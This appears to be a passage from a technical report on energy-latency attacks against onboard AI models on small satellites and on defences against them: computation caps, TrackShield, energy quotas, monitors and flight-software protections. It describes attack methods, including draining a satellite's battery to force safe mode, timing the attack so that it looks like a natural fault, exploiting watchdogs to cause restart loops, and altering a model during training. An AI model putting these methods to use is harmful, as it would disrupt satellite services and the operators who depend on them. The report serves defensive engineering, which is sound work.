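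Liu and Sun describe similar consequences for STARMELT. They say the drain may trigger low-voltage protection and then safe mode, and in the worst case could disrupt orientation and communication. They support these claims by argument, since the simulation results they cite cover only battery discharge and wear. The argument would apply to a satellite that has little spare power and fails to shed load, whether STARMELT or an onboard model causes the drain.

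### When safe mode is the aim

An attacker may want to force the satellite into safe mode rather than destroy it. A short attack can then cause a long interruption. On the illustrative satellite, less than two hours of continuous computing would bring the battery charge below 70%. If the satellite entered safe mode at that level, it might stay there for days while its operators looked for the cause. To keep the satellite from photographing a particular place, an attacker would only need to time the drain so that safe mode began before the satellite passed over.

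A customer who can only run software on a shared payload can also interrupt everyone's service if that payload draws enough power to put the whole satellite into safe mode. The attack fails if the satellite cuts power to the payload first, so the order in which it sheds loads matters for security as well as for energy.

ESA's *Saturation/Exhaustion of Spacecraft Resources* (2023), an entry in the agency's catalogue of attack techniques, describes another reason to drain a satellite's energy. A satellite that is short of energy may switch off security controls to save power, which could let an attacker gain unauthorised access or listen to communications that are no longer encrypted. The entry suggests using up the energy by flooding a payload that processes and retransmits data, or by exploiting a payload application. Overloading an onboard model would be one way to exploit such an application.

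ESA describes this as a possible technique but reports no test of it. Its success would depend on whether the satellite still checks every command cryptographically in safe mode. If it does, draining the battery interrupts the satellite's service but gives the attacker no new access. If engineers have made the checks optional to save power or simplify recovery, the attacker gains a way in while the operators are busy looking for a fault.

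The attacker may also try to make the switch to safe mode look like it had a natural cause. Liu and Sun warn that a capable attacker could act during a solar storm, when radiation causes more faults than usual. Operators who expect such faults might restore the satellite without looking for malicious software or an altered model. The drain could then start again as soon as the AI computer came back on.

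## Limits, monitors and fallbacks that fit a small power budget

An operator who switches an AI computer back on after a power drain may not know whether the cause is gone. The most dependable protections are therefore hard limits on work, time or energy, which don't require the software to recognise an attack. Changes to a model can weaken an attack but don't guarantee a limit, and monitors only raise an alarm. All of these protections take up some power or time or reduce accuracy, and a small satellite has little of any to spare.

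### Where a limit has to sit

An admission cap limits the number of items that enter a computation-heavy step. In an object detector, that step is often non-maximum suppression (NMS). If the software admits only the 1,000 boxes with the highest confidence, NMS makes at most 499,500 comparisons, whatever the image shows.

A cap on results, such as EVADE's detection cap, limits only how many detections NMS outputs. It would also reduce computation if NMS stopped on reaching the cap. With 8,000 candidates and a cap of 300, NMS would then need at most 300 × 8,000 = 2.4 million comparisons instead of 32 million. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, the widely used Ultralytics software doesn't stop early.

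A cap on a language model's output tokens limits the computation it uses to write an answer, but not the computation it uses to read a long request.

Caps reduce accuracy when a legitimate input exceeds them. A designer can estimate how many ships fit into one image of a port, but it is harder to predict how many tokens a model needs to explain an unfamiliar fault. Separate caps also don't protect a deadline unless their total fits within it. Suppose an analysis has three stages that normally take one second each, and each is capped at three seconds. An attacker can stay within all three caps and still make the analysis take nine seconds, which exceeds CogniSAT-6's 6-second limit.

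### TrackShield

TrackShield is a defence against SlowTrack, the attack that fills a tracker's memory with false objects. Gu and colleagues built it into ByteTrack, which matches tracks with detections in three rounds per frame. Before each round, TrackShield caps both the tracks and the detections that may take part. The team set the caps just above the level that 99% of ordinary frames stay within. For the main test video, this allowed 24 tracks and 20 detections in the first round, 4 and 19 in the second, and 2 and 4 in the third. The tracker therefore never compares more than

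24 × 20 + 4 × 19 + 2 × 4 = 564 pairs per frame

TrackShield also monitors six counts and ratios, such as the number of tracks in memory and the share of detections that match a track. It monitors these instead of running times because an alarm based on time would also go off when the chip slows down to avoid overheating. After one unusual frame, TrackShield accepts at most 15 new tracks per frame. If three of the last five frames were unusual, it also deletes tracks that are young or poorly matched.

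The table shows the effect of each part on an attacked video, measured on a Jetson AGX Orin. The deadline is 50 milliseconds because the detector alone often needs more than 33.

| Protection | Average tracks in memory | Average tracking time | Frames that miss the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 100% |
| Monitor and its responses | 365.0 | 44.18 ms | 100% |
| Admission caps | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 79.6% |
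| Both | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 0.7% |

The caps alone removed most of the delay, but the system reliably met its deadline only with both parts of the defence. On the six videos where the attack worked, the full defence cut tracking time by a factor of 23 to 27.

On ordinary video, TrackShield raises tracking time by a third, from 3.27 to 4.35 milliseconds per frame, but hardly changes the time for the whole system. It also lowers the tracker's accuracy score from 57.57 to 56.51. At a more sensitive setting, the score fell to 17.43 because the monitor treated nearly every frame as an attack and deleted every new track.

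The defence does not keep the tracker accurate during an attack. The ordinary video had about 20 tracks in memory, so an average of 1.8 means that the tracker has lost the real objects too. In a separate accuracy test, the protected tracker missed 12,047 of 12,075 pedestrian positions. The unprotected one missed 8,263 and reported 189,508 false ones, so its output was useless as well. Gu and colleagues argue that a prompt but poor result at least gives other software a chance to respond. A spacecraft approaching another object could use that chance to back away, provided its software doesn't treat a nearly empty track list as evidence that nothing is nearby.

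TrackShield doesn't limit work outside the three rounds. In a test with another tracker, BoT-SORT, it cut tracking time under attack only from 26.65 to 10.94 seconds per frame. Comparing the appearance of detected objects, which happens before the caps apply, took about 10.85 of those 10.94 seconds. The team also reused attacks designed for an unprotected system. An attacker who knows about TrackShield still can't exceed 564 pairs, but might avoid the monitor or attack a step that has no cap.

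### The price of a simpler cap

In the TrackFlood tests, Gu and colleagues placed a simpler cap between the detector and the tracker. It passes on only the highest-confidence detections and needs no changes to the tracker. The table shows the result for ByteTrack under the attack that changes pixels by at most 8 levels.

| Detector | Cap per frame | Detections kept on ordinary frames | Total time under attack |
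|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | None | 100% | 1.08 times normal |
| RT-DETR | 20 | 70% | 1.06 times |
| RT-DETR | 10 | 42% | 1.01 times |
| YOLO26 | None | 100% | 1.17 times |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 95% | 1.10 times |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 67% | 1.03 times |

With RT-DETR, capping detections to remove an 8% slowdown meant discarding 58% of them on ordinary frames. Some of those may have been false, since the team counted detections without checking them against the real objects. Even so, the loss isn't worth it, because the attack at this strength didn't make ByteTrack miss any deadlines. A cap makes more sense against the stronger attack, which did cause missed deadlines, but the team didn't test it there.

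Another version of the cap allows up to three detections in each region of the image, so that an attacker can't fill the tracker with widely scattered objects. It kept 88% of YOLO26's ordinary detections but only 33% of RT-DETR's. On a satellite that looks for ships, it would discard most detections in a crowded harbour but keep almost all of those on the open sea.

Both versions limit detections per frame, and no such limit stops false tracks from building up in memory. An attacker who knows the limit could also give false objects higher confidence than real ones, so that the limit discards the real ones.

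### Time limits and energy quotas

A time limit stops a computation after a set period, whatever caused the delay. Ultralytics sets one for NMS and skips the remaining images in a batch when time runs out. The limit has to leave enough time for the steps that follow. If a backup method for CogniSAT-6 took half a second, the network would have to stop after 5.5 seconds to meet the 6-second deadline. Engineers also have to check that their AI accelerator can abandon an inference halfway, since a limit that takes effect only between inferences can't stop one that overruns.

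Designers can avoid variable running times by using a model that does the same work on every image. In the earlier example of a network with three exits, this means always running all the layers. The average work rises from 0.34 of a full pass to 1, so the satellite always uses as much energy as it would under a successful attack. Keeping the exits and reserving enough time and energy for the full network uses less energy when there is no attack. Even a fixed number of operations doesn't guarantee a fixed running time, because other programs may compete for the same memory.

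An energy quota limits how much energy a task may use in one orbit. The software multiplies the computer's power draw by its running time, keeps a running total and stops the task when it reaches the quota. The AI computers on the two illustrative satellites normally use 2.5 watt-hours per orbit. The satellite with the ample power supply has another 10.2 watt-hours to spare, so a quota of 5 watt-hours would still leave it 7.7 in the worst case. The other has only 0.7 watt-hours to spare, so its quota can't exceed about 3.2. An unusually busy orbit might reach that limit even without an attack, and the remaining images in that orbit would then go unprocessed.

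On a shared payload, each customer needs a separate quota, or one customer could use up everyone's energy. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes a similar defence, Bounded Escalation, for the cloud service that GateDrain attacks. It gives each sender a budget and reserves capacity for known users. The individual budgets didn't limit the total when an attacker used many false identities, so the team added an overall limit. After that, 99% of legitimate requests finished within 85 milliseconds, down from about 1.7 seconds, but the service turned away 52.1% of legitimate requests from unidentified users, up from 2.8%. A satellite operator usually knows every customer, which should make individual quotas work better.

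### Training and pruning

Engineers can also train a detector to produce fewer false objects. The defence in *Can't Slow me Down* adds attacked images to the training data, penalises the network for finding objects in the background, and accounts for how much work the target hardware can handle. It more than tripled a detector's speed under attack. The extra computing happens on the ground before launch, so the defence needs no additional power in orbit. However, it can lower accuracy on ordinary images, and a new attack may get around it.

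This training can greatly reduce accuracy. In an experiment cited in the survey by Gu and colleagues, similar training almost completely stopped an attack on the early exits of a language network, but accuracy on ordinary text fell by 8 to 18 percentage points.

The survey cites pruning as a defense against sponge poisoning. Pruning reduced a model's energy use under attack from about 4 times normal to about 1.3 times, again with some loss of accuracy. Given the weakness that Barsbey and colleagues found in heavily compressed networks, engineers should test the pruned network for wrong answers as well as energy use.

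Some defences change the image before it reaches the model. Randomly resizing the image cut NMS time by up to 90% on one attacked detector, and a special form of JPEG compression restored early exits in at least 85% of cases. These results may not hold against an attacker who expects the change. In the GateDrain tests, attacks designed with the defence in mind defeated all 12 methods of this kind.

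### What monitors can detect

A monitor is worth its power only if it measures something that the attack changes. In *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, Bouhlal and Brust of the German Aerospace Center tested three kinds of measurement on a network that marks ships in satellite images. They made 10,000 altered images with each of several methods, including FGSM, PGD, blurring and random noise. For each method, they trained a classifier to tell the altered images from ordinary ones.

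Each classifier's score is the probability that it rates a random altered image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

| Measurements | Score |
|---|---|
| Hardware: processor use, memory, temperature and power | 0.48 to 0.51 |
| Model: its output values and the time for each operation | 0.52 to 0.89 |
| Image: texture, brightness, fine detail and similar features | 1.00 |

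The hardware readings detected attacks no better than guessing. Bouhlal and Brust suggest that the readings covered the whole computer, so background programs hid any small change. The attacks may also have barely changed the readings, since they are designed to cause wrong answers and an ordinary network does the same arithmetic on every image. Among the model measurements, the output values were more useful than the running times.

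The study didn't test resource exhaustion, so its results don't rule out using power and timing monitors against it. An attack that quadruples a system's running time must show up in timing measurements. An attack that adds 1 to 3% to a classifier's energy use could easily be indistinguishable from noise, but it would also do little harm.

The perfect score for image features should also be treated with caution. Each classifier was trained on the same kind of alteration it had to find, and some alterations, such as inverted colours, are obvious. The attacker made no attempt to avoid detection. The study doesn't report how much time or energy it takes to calculate the features, which a satellite would have to do for every image.

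Earlier studies of hardware readings have had conflicting results. Bouhlal and Brust cite one study that used failed lookups in a processor's fast memory to detect up to 99.25% of altered images, and another that found no reliable pattern in similar counters. A third recorded activity inside the network, including its share of zeros, and detected up to 98% of the images from one attack. Counting zeros is also a suitable way to detect attacks on activation sparsity, because these attacks have to reduce the number of zeros. On a satellite, such a monitor could raise false alarms over open sea or unbroken cloud, which tend to produce fewer zeros even without an attack.

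Requiring several unusual readings reduces false alarms. If each ordinary image has an independent 1% chance of looking unusual, the chance that at least three out of five do is about 1 in 100,000. Consecutive satellite images often show similar scenes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

### Intrusion detectors for CubeSats

An intrusion detector looks for signs of an attack anywhere on the satellite instead of in one model's input. Fayyaz and colleagues describe one for CubeSats that uses small neural networks to check messages on the data link between subsystems. One network checks each message's timing and sender, and another checks its contents. The detector's score, which is lowered by both missed attacks and false alarms, was 99.59% for floods of messages, 90.23% for subtly altered messages and 87.66% for messages that an attacker recorded and resent.

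The training data came from drones, so the detector may do worse on a satellite. Its developers tested it on an engineering model and planned a launch in the second half of 2024, but Fayyaz and colleagues found no public confirmation that it flew. The detector would probably miss a sponge image, because the image arrives as an ordinary message of ordinary size.

In *Beyond Obscurity*, Davis, Slay and Arachchilage propose a detector that learns a satellite's normal behaviour from tests before launch and from its first orbits. It needs no examples of attacks, which are scarce for spacecraft, but it can't tell an attack from a fault. If someone had already altered the onboard AI model to use more energy, the detector would learn the higher consumption as normal.

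Even a small detector can strain the power budget if it never switches off. One that draws 0.1 watts uses about 0.16 watt-hours per orbit, nearly a quarter of the second illustrative satellite's spare energy. Engineers can avoid most of this energy use by having an existing program compare a few counters with their expected values.

### Protections in the flight software

Most flight computers have a watchdog timer, a circuit that counts down and restarts the computer when the count reaches zero. Working software keeps resetting the count, so the computer restarts only if the software hangs. A slow model may never trigger the watchdog, because the small program that resets it can keep running while the model falls behind.

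NASA's core Flight System (cFS) includes a Health and Safety program that checks other programs individually:

1. Each program increases a counter every time it completes a cycle of its work.
2. Health and Safety reads the counters at regular intervals.
3. If a counter stops changing for too long, it takes the action that engineers have chosen, such as sending a warning, restarting that program or restarting the processor.
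4. It also resets the watchdog, so the computer restarts if Health and Safety itself hangs.

Health and Safety can also estimate how busy the processor is and send a warning if the load stays too high, but the warning doesn't stop the program that causes the load. The estimate may not cover a model that runs on a separate GPU or AI accelerator, so engineers would need to monitor that chip separately.

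A partitioned schedule protects essential software without having to detect an attack. It divides a repeating period into fixed windows and gives each program its own window and its own area of memory. For example, flight control might get 600 milliseconds of every second and an onboard model 300. If an attack makes the model need ten times as long, the model takes ten times as many windows, but flight control keeps its 600 milliseconds. In a strict schedule, no other program can use the time the model leaves unused, so the processor sits idle. Partitioning also doesn't stop the model from using more energy.

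cFS has programs that compare measurements with limits and run stored commands when a value stays outside them. Engineers can use these programs to shed load, for example by switching off the AI computer when the battery falls to 70% and switching it on again at 85%. The battery level that triggers safe mode should be lower than the level that switches off the AI computer.

The satellite can then switch from the model to a simple rule. A satellite like CogniSAT-6 could photograph the ground straight below if its cloud analysis is late. This takes almost no computing, though some pictures will show only cloud. If a cloud filter fails, the satellite could keep every image until its storage fills. It would need more downlink, but it wouldn't delete clear pictures.

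### Triggering a protection on purpose

An attacker who knows how a protection works may be able to use it to stop the service. Suppose a crafted image makes the software hang, the watchdog waits 10 seconds before restarting the computer, and the restart takes two minutes. Sending one such image every 130 seconds would keep the computer out of service, with far less effort than an attack that has to keep a processor busy.

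An image that stays in storage could even cause a restart loop like Spirit's. To prevent this, the software can note which image it is about to process and erase the note when it finishes. If the note is still there after a restart, the software skips that image. This takes one small write and one erasure per image. A limit on the number of restarts also helps, as long as the computer then starts without the AI software instead of not starting at all.

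Load shedding can cause a similar cycle. On the first illustrative satellite, 15% of the 40 watt-hour battery is 6 watt-hours. An AI computer that runs continuously drains this in about 51 minutes, averaged over sunlight and shadow, and recharging takes about 45 minutes. If the drain resumes each time the computer comes back on, the battery never falls below 70%, but the AI computer is off for almost half the time. Keeping it off until an operator has looked at the data would protect the battery better, but would let a single attack interrupt the service for hours.

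An attacker may target the backup rule instead of the model. If the rule for detecting cloud were a simple brightness limit, a white sheet on the ground could fool it. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, if a system refuses to answer when it can't verify a result, an attacker can deny service by repeatedly provoking refusals. Engineers therefore have to test both the model and the backup against attack, especially if the backup can delete data or move the spacecraft.

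### Commands and model updates

Limits are of little use if an attacker can change them, so the satellite needs to authenticate commands. The ground station uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each message. The satellite repeats the calculation and rejects the command if the codes differ. A counter in each message lets the satellite also reject a valid command that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

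The developer signs each model update with a private key, and the satellite checks the signature with the matching public key. Most of the computation in this check is calculating a hash, a short fingerprint of the file. If this takes 50 processor cycles per byte, a 4 MB model needs about one second on a 200 MHz processor. The satellite should also refuse older versions, or an attacker could reinstall a signed model with a known weakness.

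A valid signature proves who approved a file but doesn't prove that the model is safe. If someone altered the model during training, the developer would sign the altered version. Measuring the model's running time and energy use before signing could reveal a large increase in either. The signature check can also fail. Davis and colleagues describe a researcher who disturbed the voltage in a Starlink user terminal so that it skipped the check and ran his code. The attack required physical access to the terminal, so it is impractical against a satellite in orbit.

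### What security guidance covers

General guidance on AI security already covers resource exhaustion. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists energy-latency attacks among eleven major attacks on AI. It matches these to an entry of the same name in the 2025 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and to "cost harvesting" in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the research organisation MITRE.

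Guidance for spacecraft includes ESA's catalogue, whose entry on exhausting a spacecraft's resources covers payload applications in general, and SPARTA, the Aerospace Corporation's catalogue of attack techniques against space systems. Shigol and colleagues reviewed work on AI security and satellite security. They found that the AI frameworks don't address the limits of a spacecraft, and that studies of satellite security, including those that use SPARTA, generally overlook attacks on machine learning and the effects of limited power and computing.

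According to Davis and colleagues, US rules from 2025 make real-time onboard intrusion detection and prevention part of the minimum defence for space systems that support national security. These rules could require small satellites to use power to run a detector, whether or not it detects an overloaded model.

Davis and colleagues also propose a standard set of security tests for CubeSats, comparable to the vibration and vacuum tests that satellites undergo before launch. The set would cover weak authentication, replayed commands and denial of service, with a pass or fail for each. Engineers could extend the denial-of-service test to onboard AI by running the flight hardware on the most demanding inputs they can find, then checking whether the satellite still meets its deadlines and recharges its battery.
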